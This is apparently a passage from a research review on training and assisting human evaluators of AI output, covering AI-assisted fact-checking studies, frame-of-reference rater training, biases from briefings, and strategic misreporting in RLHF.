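*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of an AI's assessment help people and which mislead them. The AI assistant, built at Google DeepMind, fact-checked sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a single person and 81% for a majority vote of several people.

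The researchers therefore asked people to judge only the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The majority vote was correct on 71% of these, compared with 61% for the assistant. Combining people's votes with the assistant's judgments raised overall accuracy to 89%.

They then tried nine kinds of help, with about 70 people for each. Search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, worked best. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the evidence were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did no harm: people who saw it were right 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people without help.

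Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the assistant was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. This happened even though the screen warned them in several places that the assistant could be misleading. Showing two opposing cases side by side neither helped nor harmed, which is a reason for caution about the similar format that did well in Palod and colleagues' study. With only the evidence to help them, people judged the difficult sentences with 91% overall accuracy.

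In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. They collected judgments from 416 people and took a majority vote of three on each question. Some people saw up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Others worked through smaller questions, many of which the AI had already answered.

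| | No help | Three possible answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36–37% | 21% | 22% |
| Unsafe plans that people recognised | 90% | 81% | 85% |

People corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes but agreed with it more often when it was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. With the agent plans, they raised fewer false alarms about safe plans but missed more unsafe ones. This trade-off is bad when the feedback is meant to find the AI's mistakes.

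Hiding which answer the AI favoured didn't solve the problem. In some lie-detection questions, the AI's favourite was wrong but another answer on the list was right. People who picked from the list in those cases chose the right answer only 11% of the time, well below chance. Whatever led the AI to the wrong answer, perhaps a reason that was easy to argue for, may have led people to it too.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. The assistants also could not search the web, even for factual questions. Showing three possible answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions, and the drop might have been smaller with an assistant that could look things up.

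### What evaluators still need to know

Sources and quoted evidence come closest to replacing task knowledge because they supply the facts that evaluators lack. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched someone use ChatGPT to work out how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at a source and corrected it. This required no prior knowledge of Go, only opening the source and understanding what it meant for the calculation.

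Evaluators seem to need more background knowledge to benefit from feature importance and written reasoning. Ghai and colleagues' charts mainly helped people who already knew something about incomes. Palod and colleagues similarly found that reasoning and summaries were most useful to people familiar with the kind of problem, while arguments on both sides were most useful to people who doubted that they could solve it. Both studies were small, but they support matching the explanation to what the evaluator knows. A developer whose evaluators are pharmacists could show them a chatbot's reasoning about a drug interaction, while one with untrained evaluators would do better to show them the relevant passage from a drug reference.

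A tool may also not help someone who doesn't understand the task's rules. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong table cell. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the task's definitions, such as whether a figure covered the whole company. The researchers had explained these definitions in a tutorial and repeated them at the bottom of every screen, so people evidently needed more than a reminder. Practice with corrections might have helped, but the study didn't test it.

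Evaluators can also stop needing a tool as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of fact-checkers, now more experienced, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83%, though some of this may be because weaker participants had dropped out. Quoted evidence no longer improved their judgments of the difficult sentences, and the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Showing evidence may therefore be a good substitute for experience when evaluators work for an hour or two, but a developer who employs them for months would need to keep testing whether it still helps.

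## Training evaluators to apply a shared standard

Employers had trouble with inconsistent evaluators long before AI developers did. Two managers may score the same employee differently because one is more generous, or because one cares about tact and the other about sales. Psychologists have been training managers to score people better since at least the 1940s, so they have far more evidence than AI researchers on what happens when you teach evaluators before they give scores.

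This evidence is about teaching a standard. A manager training to appraise sales staff learns what the company counts as good selling, but not how a salesperson's mind works. Similarly, chatbot evaluators can be taught what makes an answer good without learning anything about language models.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) describes four kinds of training for evaluators. Rater error training warns people about common scoring mistakes. Performance dimension training explains each quality they have to score, and behavioural observation training teaches them to notice and remember what someone did. Frame-of-reference training shows them what good, average and poor work looks like on each quality. The sharpest contrast in the research is between error training, which often fails, and frame-of-reference training, which usually works.

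### Warning evaluators about their errors

Error training mostly targets halo error and leniency. Halo error means letting an overall impression influence the scores for separate qualities, which makes those scores more alike than they should be. For example, an evaluator might rate a chatbot's facts as accurate because they find it charming. Leniency means scoring everyone too generously.

In the earliest training, a trainer defined these errors and told people to avoid them. By the 1970s, trainers were running workshops in which people scored videotaped employees and learned which errors they had made. Halo and leniency went down, and researchers assumed accuracy had gone up. But Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, counts only three published studies before 1981 that checked whether it had, and none found an improvement.

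One of the three studies, by Bernardin and Pence in 1980, found that people given error training were less accurate than people given no training. They measured accuracy as the average distance between a person's scores and a set of target scores from a separate group. They thought the training had taught people a new response set, a habit of answering in a certain pattern regardless of what they are judging, which in this case meant giving lower scores and spreading them out.

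Warning evaluators about leniency and halo can make their scores less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose experts would give a chatbot's answer 6 out of 7 for accuracy, 6 for clarity and 5 for completeness. An untrained evaluator likes the answer and gives it 6 for everything, so the scores are off by a third of a point on average. After the warning, the same evaluator gives 5, 3 and 4. These scores seem to distinguish better between the three qualities, but they are off by 1.67 points on average.

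The training assumes that high or similar scores are mistakes, when they may be correct. Companies try to hire good people, and bad workers tend to leave, so most of the remaining staff may deserve high scores. Someone who plans well may also communicate well, and so deserve similar scores for both. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) cites a summary of four studies in which raters who showed more halo, meaning they gave a person similar scores for different qualities, were slightly *more* accurate, although the relationship was weak. The same problem could easily arise with a capable chatbot. If most of its answers are good, evaluators trained to use the whole scale will have to invent faults to justify low scores.

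Leniency matters less when evaluators compare two answers, because someone who is equally generous to both will still pick the better one. Halo error remains a problem, because an evaluator asked to choose the more accurate answer may choose the friendlier one instead. Warning evaluators to spread out their scores doesn't help them check the facts.

### Teaching what good and bad work look like

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training. The trainer explains each quality being scored and describes behaviour that would earn a high, middling or low score. Evaluators then score practice examples and justify their scores, and the trainer gives the correct scores and explains them. For a chatbot's answers about medicines, the trainer might show one that names a dangerous interaction, another that only advises caution, and a third that wrongly calls the combination safe.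 The evaluators would score all three and discuss where their scores differed from the correct ones.

Pulakos tested a lesson of this kind against error training. She randomly assigned 108 people to take one, both or neither, then had them all score people on videotape. The lesson in standards made people more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but didn't affect accuracy. People who took both were less accurate than those who had only learned the standards, so error training seems to have undone some of the benefit.

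She argues that error training draws people's attention to their own scores and away from the employee. Someone wondering whether they have given too many sixes is more likely to miss what happens next in the video. Frame-of-reference training gives people categories that make what they see easier to notice and remember. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment measured scores, not attention.

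Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, found a better result for combined training. In separate studies of 85 students and 42 employees, people who took a course covering all four kinds of training came closest to experts' scores for how well an employee did the assigned tasks. People who took only error training learned more about biases than every group except the combined one, but they didn't score the employee more accurately. The student groups had only 15 to 19 people each. No group took the full course without error training, so it's unclear whether that part helped.

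### How large the effect is

Analyses that pool many experiments on frame-of-reference training report its effect on accuracy as d, the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Woehr and Huffcutt found a d of 0.83, according to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues. *Rater training revisited*, by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and found a d of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained person is more accurate than about 80% of untrained people by the older estimate and about 69% by the newer one. The newer estimate is more trustworthy because it rests on more studies, and it is still a useful gain for a lesson that often takes 30 to 90 minutes.

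The gain also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest improvements on Borman's differential accuracy, which is the correlation between a person's scores and the experts'. Suppose experts give three employees 3, 5 and 6, and a manager gives them 1, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect, although every score is two points too low. Stamoulis considers this a flaw in the measure, and it is one when the scores decide who has earned a bonus. But RLHF mostly uses comparisons, where only the order of the answers matters, so a lesson that helps people get the order right could be valuable even if their scores stay too low.

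There is some evidence that training can also be a better use of money than alternatives such as hiring more evaluators. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues compared teams of assessors that differed in size, training and background, using scores from a simulated job selection in which candidates gave a presentation. Training had the strongest effect on accuracy.

Frame-of-reference training may help evaluators mainly when they score poor work. In four experiments between 2007 and 2012, 471 American students scored videos of two executives, one stronger and one weaker, each holding a meeting with a subordinate. Some students had taken 45 minutes of the training, and the others had watched a general video about appraisal. Both groups gave the stronger executive similar scores, but the untrained students scored the weaker one higher on five of six ratings. The difference between the two executives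 accounted for 55% of the variation in the trained students' scores and 34% in the untrained students' scores. Results differed little among the three universities that ran the training.

With only two videos, something else about the executives, such as their age or looks, could have produced this pattern. The untrained group also had no practice video. If the pattern holds for chatbots, a lesson would help evaluators most with clearly bad answers and less with choosing between two good ones. It would therefore be more useful for safety testing than for improving a model that already writes well.

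### Explanation or practice

Frame-of-reference training combines an explanation of the standard with practice and correction. Many experiments compared people who received all three with people who received none, and some also gave the trained group more time. The training's success therefore doesn't show that the explanation itself helps.

*Rater training*, an experiment that tested the parts of training separately, suggests that practice matters more than explaining the standard. Scoring practice examples made people more accurate, and feedback on those scores increased the gain. Explaining the standard made people agree with one another more, but it didn't make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Bernardin and Pence's study also suggests that practice matters. Besides error training, they tested a 45-minute lesson in which people discussed the qualities to score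 and examples of each level, but didn't practice scoring. People who took this lesson scored more accurately than people who had error training, but no more accurately than people who had no training.

If this holds for chatbots, a developer with half an hour to train evaluators should shorten the presentation and have them judge ten answers with corrections. It would also explain why a long document of guidelines might raise agreement without changing accuracy.

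Evaluators' training has to match the kind of rating they will do. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) showed this with 144 students, who watched videos of managers talking to a difficult subordinate. Half scored the quality of each manager's behaviour from 1 to 7, and half counted how often the manager did particular things, from 0 to 3 or more. Within each half, some students had learned standards of quality, some had memorised the behaviours to count, and the rest had done an unrelated role-play exercise. The table shows each group's average distance from the experts' answers, so lower is better.

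| Task | Learned standards of quality | Learned what to count | Role play only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring quality | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Counting behaviours | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Students who had learned standards of quality were no better at counting than those who had learned nothing. Pulakos suggests that once you have classed someone as a good manager, you remember what a good manager would do instead of what this one did. Learning what to count helped people score quality, but less than learning the standards did.

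AI developers ask evaluators both to choose the more helpful of two answers and to mark every unsupported claim in an answer. Evaluators need examples of more and less helpful answers for the first task and practice in finding unsupported claims for the second. A lesson on overall quality might make them worse at the second task by leading them to skim an answer that seems good.

Bernardin and Buckley thought the training should focus on people with unusual standards, since the others already knew what the organisation wanted. Stamoulis tested this and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy, but not especially for people with unusual standards. A developer who trains only evaluators who disagree with the rest could therefore miss some of the benefit.

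### Agreement with experts

In these experiments, "accuracy" means closeness to experts' scores. For the counting task, Pulakos had ten experts read the scripts of the videos beforehand, and kept only the items on which at least eight gave the same count. For the 471 students, the experts were three graduate students who scored the videos separately and then agreed on a joint score. The trainer also uses experts' scores to correct people's practice answers, so a lesson may improve "accuracy" by teaching people the experts' tastes.

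How much this matters depends on what the evaluators are judging. Whether a manager asked the subordinate a particular question is a fact, which experts with a script and plenty of time can judge reliably. But the choice between a 5 and a 6 for leadership is partly a matter of convention. Evaluators who extend the designers' judgment are trained in order to learn that convention. In the other roles that Coyne describes, the same gain in "accuracy" could make the feedback less useful.

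A developer can partly avoid this circularity by comparing trained evaluators' judgments with something the trainers didn't decide. For code, this could be whether the program passes tests that neither the trainers nor the evaluators have seen. For medical answers, it could be the judgment of pharmacists who didn't help write the lesson, although they might share the trainers' mistakes. For tone, the only comparison available may be with the opinions of the people who will use the chatbot.

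Studies from medicine also suggest that the effects of such training are limited. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of training for people who examine medical and other health students. Most of the programmes that tried to align examiners' scoring used frame-of-reference methods, often with videos and group discussion. Some made scoring modestly more accurate or consistent, while others changed little or just made examiners stricter. In one study, examiners who had discussed the marking scheme, some for more than two hours, were no more consistent with one another when they rescored the same videos two months later.

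Surgeons seem equally hard to train. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' stitching and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. The sample was small, but training could plausibly do less for surgeons than for psychology students because surgeons already have firm ideas about what makes a good knot. Most of the 471 students had never rated anyone's performance, so they had few ideas to give up. Thampy and colleagues mention similar findings from workplace assessment, where training may influence experienced examiners less, especially if its standard conflicts with their own. A developer might therefore gain more from training newly hired crowdworkers than from training doctors, even though doctors' mistakes are harder for others to catch.

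Where training helped medical examiners, the benefit was clearest for borderline performances. In the student experiments, it was instead clearest for the weaker of two executives, but both results suggest that evaluators need little help to recognise plainly good work. Thampy and colleagues also note that trainers rarely settle whether they want examiners to give the same scores or to reason in the same way. Two evaluators can both reject a chatbot's answer, one because it gives the wrong dose and the other because it is too long, and a trainer who looks only at their votes won't notice the difference.

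### Learning to judge AI text

In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues tried to train people to distinguish stories, news articles and recipes written by GPT-3, an early large language model, from those written by humans. Untrained people did no better than chance. The researchers then gave people detailed instructions, annotated examples, or pairs of human and machine texts to compare. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement wasn't significant across all three types of text.

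Recognizing machine-written text is a different skill from judging quality, since both people and machines can write good or bad answers. It is also closer to knowledge of the AI, because the lessons taught people what a model's writing tends to look like. That knowledge goes out of date whenever the model changes, but a standard such as "don't invent citations" still applies.

Long experience may work much better than a short lesson. In 2025, Jenna Russell and colleagues tested five people who often used language models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. This shows that the earlier failure wasn't a fixed limit on human ability. It doesn't show that anyone could reach the same level with practice, because these people had chosen to use language models often.

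*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) examines what people learn from annotating. Twenty-five annotators labelled AI-written conversations in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten of the annotators were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, appeared and described the likely consequences. All had a lesson on the definitions. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

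| | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per conversation | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Certainty (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Agreement among experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Mental workload (higher is harder) | 51 | 61 |

People became faster and more certain, but agreement across the whole group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa), barely changed. In the internet radio study, too, just using the system raised people's confidence but not their understanding. The experts gained more than the non-experts. They listed about one more consequence per conversation the second time, while the non-experts listed almost the same number as before.

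The researchers also tested whether the later labels were better for training an AI. They gave a language model 30 labelled conversations as examples and measured how much its labels overlapped with the annotators', on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.521 with the earlier labels and 0.536 with the later ones. A smaller model trained on the labels also improved slightly, from 0.268 to 0.275.

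Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of better data, but it could also mean that the annotators developed shared habits during those two weeks. The models were tested against labels that the same people had given the other conversations, so shared habits would make the later labels match the test labels better even if the habits were wrong. The annotators also had a question-and-answer session after the first round, so practice may not be the only cause of the change. A fairer test would use labels from experts who took no part in the project.

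### What AI developers teach

In published work, AI developers describe how they choose and instruct evaluators more often than they report testing whether the instruction works. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models describes a series of tests for prospective annotators, covering grammar, reading, writing and the company's view of sensitive topics. In one test, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26. This test resembles the practice stage of frame-of-reference training, but Meta used it to select people, and those who passed may already have agreed with the company.

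Selecting evaluators may achieve less than it seems to. For its InstructGPT project, OpenAI screened evaluators partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgments. It also hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test, to check whether the model pleased people who hadn't helped train it. The screened evaluators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons and the unscreened ones on about 77%, so screening wasn't necessary for that level of agreement. Shared instructions may have been enough, or the better answer may usually have been obvious.

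The standard also changed during the project. OpenAI told evaluators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. An evaluator who had learned the first standard well would have had to unlearn part of it. Anyone who reuses old comparisons to train a new model needs to know which standard the evaluators were following, because the comparisons don't record it.

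Developers have since published much more about their standards. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI said it would use the document to guide the people who create and rate training data. It includes worked examples of better and worse answers, which frame-of-reference training could use. Evaluators would still need to practise on new cases and learn where they had gone wrong.

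All of this training teaches evaluators a standard, as did most of the instruction given to Christiano and colleagues' contractors. The good results from workplace appraisal support teaching a standard, but they can't show whether a lesson on how the model works would also help, because appraisal trainers never had a reason to teach the equivalent. Such a lesson might help evaluators catch some errors that they have to know to look for, such as invented citations.

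## Biases that teaching can introduce

The fifth premise of the argument for teaching is that it doesn't add errors as large as the ones it removes. This premise failed for error training for managers when the training gave them a new response set and pushed their scores away from the experts'. A lesson about invented citations could similarly bias chatbot evaluators if it made them doubt every citation, including real ones. Everyone who took the lesson would then tend to make the same mistake, so averaging their ratings wouldn't remove it.

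### Shared errors and the number of evaluators

When several evaluators score the same answer, their scores can go wrong in two ways. They may share a bias b, such as scoring every answer with citations too low, and their scores may also scatter around their common average with a variance of σ². If the scatter is independent from one person to the next, the expected squared error of the average of n scores is

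$$\text{squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding evaluators reduces the error from variance but not the error from bias. Suppose untaught evaluators have a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and a lesson cuts the variance to 0.25 but raises the bias to 0.3.

| Evaluators | Squared error, untaught | Squared error, taught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010 | 0.340 |
| 9 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.115 |
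| 100 | 0.020 | 0.093 |

Teaching reduces squared error for groups of up to nine evaluators and increases it for larger groups. The break-even size is the drop in variance divided by the rise in squared bias, or 0.75/0.08, which is about 9.4. With 100 evaluators, the taught group's squared error is more than four times the untaught group's, and nearly all of the taught group's error comes from bias.

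Developers may ask only a few people about each item. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, has at least two annotations for each training item and three for each test item. But a reward model learns from all the comparisons together, so a shared bias can matter even with fewer than ten annotations per item. If taught evaluators mark down cited answers, the same pattern appears in thousands of comparisons, and the n that matters is the number of judgments involving citations. A small shared bias is much less of a concern for a company that asks three people to check one answer before publishing it.

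The example doesn't show that lessons usually add bias. Untaught evaluators can share errors too, as did those who wrongly believed the professor wanted a one-line reply. If a lesson lowered both bias and variance, taught evaluators would do better in groups of any size. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on how large the biases from teaching are. Experiments have found several ways these biases can arise.

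### Knowing that an AI is learning

The shortest lesson is to tell people that their answers will train an AI. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested its effect with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if a second player rejects the offer. The 213 participants played 24 rounds as the second player and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, supposedly from an AI or another person. Each received 5% of their earnings from one random round, so rejecting an offer of $3 or less could cost them at most 15 cents.

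About half of the participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. They rejected more low offers than the control group did, possibly only because they wanted better offers for themselves later. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with more than 300 people and told some of them that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected low offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group did.

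*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments of this kind. Some participants later played again after learning that their answers would no longer train an AI, and those who had trained one before kept their new behaviour. An evaluator who moves to a new project might similarly bring habits from the last one, even if the instructions are different.

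The AI in those experiments was learning to make offers, so rejecting low ones could plausibly teach it to be more generous. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had people train an AI to respond to offers instead. Some participants would later make offers to that AI. They could have earned more by accepting every offer, both immediately and later, because the AI would have learned to accept low offers from them. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on working out what would pay best.

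Whether the change in people's behaviour is an error depends on what the AI is meant to learn. If a company wants to predict which offers its customers will accept, the data will mislead it, because people will accept some offers they rejected while training the AI. If the company wants an AI that makes fair offers, the same data may be better than data on ordinary behaviour, because people who know what their answers are for can show how they want an AI to act instead of what they would put up with for a few cents. RLHF is usually closer to the second case, since developers ask people which answer is better rather than which one they would settle for.

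The evidence that these answers reflect people's values is mixed. Participants gave up money even when only strangers would benefit, but the amounts were tiny. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If participants were trying to teach the AI, it is also odd that they continued after it stopped learning from them. In the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, so some people may have been stricter because they felt watched. A control group that saw the webcam without any mention of AI would help separate these explanations.

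Treiman and colleagues told people that an AI would learn from them, but not how. They expect that people who knew the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings would punish low offers more. A fuller lesson could therefore shift evaluators' answers again, even if they already know they are training an AI.

### Expectations set by a description

Lessons usually include a description of the AI, and that description can change how people rate it. For *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues hired customer-support workers to pose as a chatbot that books travel. In the first study, 140 people used it to plan a trip. Most had read beforehand that the bot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. The workers didn't know which description each person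 had read.

Before the conversation, people expected the toddler and teenager bots to be less usable than the two professional ones, rating them 2.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1. Afterwards they rated the toddler and teenager bots higher, at 4.0 compared with 3.6. People were also more willing to keep using a bot they had expected to be incompetent. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, because people judge an experience by how it differs from what they expected. Similarly, with the virtual dogs, people who had seen a bad dog praised a step that others criticised.

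Other descriptions pull ratings toward what the description led people to expect, an effect psychologists call assimilation. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the first group, 79% of the second and 44% of the third believed what they had been told. People in the first group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly, although the chatbots were the same in every group.

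The description also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively. The opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. If evaluators talk to a chatbot before rating it, a briefing can therefore change how it behaves as well as how they judge it. Someone checking the transcripts might conclude that the high ratings were fair, since the chatbot had been warmer to the people who gave them.

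*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found assimilation with more recent language models. The 162 participants each used one of six GPT or Claude models to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. A web page introduced the model and gave scores for its abilities, but two thirds of participants read about a stronger or weaker model than the one they used. Before starting, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for people who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. People who often used chatbots were as susceptible as everyone else, so hiring experienced users might not prevent the problem.

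What people produced depended on which model they actually used, and the description made no significant difference. Their performance on the tasks didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. This goes further than their evidence. Each person rated a single model, and nobody compared two answers. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard they discuss, hides the models' names until people have voted. The quality scores also came from GPT-5 and correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.3, roughly the same as the raters' correlation with one another. Such a noisy measure would predict people's opinions poorly even if those opinions depended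 heavily on quality.

Developers can't correct for a description by subtracting a fixed amount, because the two effects run in opposite directions. A skilled human operated the travel bot, so it could easily exceed low expectations, which may be why the contrast effect was stronger there. Ability scores may also persuade people in a way that a comparison to a toddler doesn't. These explanations are guesses, and a developer would have to test its own briefing to find out which way it shifts feedback.

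Expectations should matter less when evaluators compare two answers from the same model than when they know the answers come from different models. If a developer tells evaluators that one answer comes from the new version, they may vote for it because of that version's reputation.

### Reading too much into a lesson

Evaluators can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease risk. Almost 80% of them had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each explanation came with two statements, which participants had to mark as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other.

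One explanation, for example, was a chart of how much each of seven medical measurements influenced the model's predictions overall. It didn't show the direction of each influence, so readers could see that glucose mattered most but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk.

People did best on the first kind of statement when they had a map of how the prediction changed with two measurements (85% correct) or the importance chart (68%). They did worse with an example of the smallest change that would alter the prediction (53%) or a description of the model's structure (50%). On the second kind, they were right only 39% of the time with the smallest-change example, and significantly less often with the other three explanations. Random guessing among the three options would have been right 33% of the time. People who wrongly thought an explanation gave them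 enough information to judge a statement were more confident than those who realized it didn't.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are especially likely to over-interpret explanations they find easy to understand. The general result is convincing, but the test may exaggerate it. "Impossible to infer" was always the right answer to the second kind of statement and never to the first, so anyone who disliked choosing it would have done well on the first kind and badly on the second. Some people may also have used outside knowledge. Many know that obesity raises the risk of diabetes, and could have marked the statement about body mass index as true without misreading the chart.

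A lesson about a chatbot can easily lead to the same mistake. Evaluators who learn that it searches the web before answering may assume that it has checked every claim against the pages it found. If they learn that its training data included medical textbooks, they may assume that its medical answers come from those books. Both lessons could make evaluators less careful even if they are accurate. A trainer can state the limits directly, for instance by adding that the chatbot sometimes cites a page that doesn't support its claim. But reminders don't always work. The music listeners had a full list of a recommender's inputs and still imagined others.

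### Strategic answers

Evaluators who know how their feedback will be used can adjust it to get the result they want. Suppose two evaluators give an AI's answer 8 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 6. Their honest scores average 7.3. If the third evaluator knows that the developer averages the scores, they can report 2 instead, which lowers the average to 6. This wouldn't work if the developer used the median, the middle score, because it is 8 whether the third evaluator reports 6 or 2.

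The median has a serious drawback for safety because it limits the influence of justified extreme scores as well as exaggerated ones. If the third evaluator scores the answer 1 because it recommends a fatal dose that the others overlooked, the median is still 8.

Evaluators who only choose between two answers can exaggerate their preferences across many votes, though not in a single one. Suppose two evaluators each pick the longer of two replies 73% of the time, and a third picks the shorter one 73% of the time. The shorter reply gets 42% of all votes, so the AI learns to write longer ones. If the third evaluator picks the shorter reply every time, its share rises to 51% and the AI learns to write shorter ones. Under the logistic formula, unusually consistent choices count as evidence of a strong preference, whether or not the evaluator has one.

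People change their feedback when they learn how an algorithm uses it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed the results for 657. They told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same collection, so the recommendations can't explain the difference.

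The participants may just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue against this because people also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end of the session. That is good evidence that people plan ahead, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If people used the information to get better recommendations, it should have changed behavior more among those who expected some. The researchers found no significant sign of this, though people who expected none may have been following habits from services like Spotify.

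Pressing "like" more often isn't necessarily dishonest, and may give the algorithm more to learn from. But nearly half of the participants also reported trying to influence the algorithms they use in everyday life. Some ignored songs they enjoyed so that the service wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. An algorithm that treated ignoring a song as a sign of dislike would wrongly infer that these participants disliked the songs.

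Paid chatbot evaluators usually have less to gain from answering strategically, since they may never use the finished system. Knowing how developers combine their answers gives evaluators the opportunity, but they also need a reason. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on combining preferences with machine learning, is therefore too sweeping when it describes annotators as strategic once they have this knowledge. Some people will have a reason, such as users training their own assistant or campaigners rating answers about abortion. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

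In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study evaluators who disagree about what an AI should do and misreport their preferences to get their way. They prove that in the worst case a single such evaluator can make one existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy. In their example, the evaluator exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about, which gives them extra influence over everything else.

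Removing every incentive to misreport can also leave evaluators much less satisfied on average. A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k evaluators, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten evaluators. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. The theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed person decide or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can ignore what most people want.

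Their own method is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each evaluator's values separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses behaviour that does well even on a pessimistic reading of the data. Evaluators then have little to gain from misreporting their values, provided that the AI can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That assumption is doubtful for chatbots, which can't make a reply both very short and very thorough. The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Part of the error bound grows in proportion to the number of evaluators and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes, so if the number of evaluators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

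Another approach is to pay people in a way that makes honesty their best option. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) tested such payments in simulations with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Groups could gain by misreporting their preferences only without the payments. The result assumes that every group works out its best strategy and follows it. Real evaluators may not behave this way, given that the bonus Beck and colleagues offered for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

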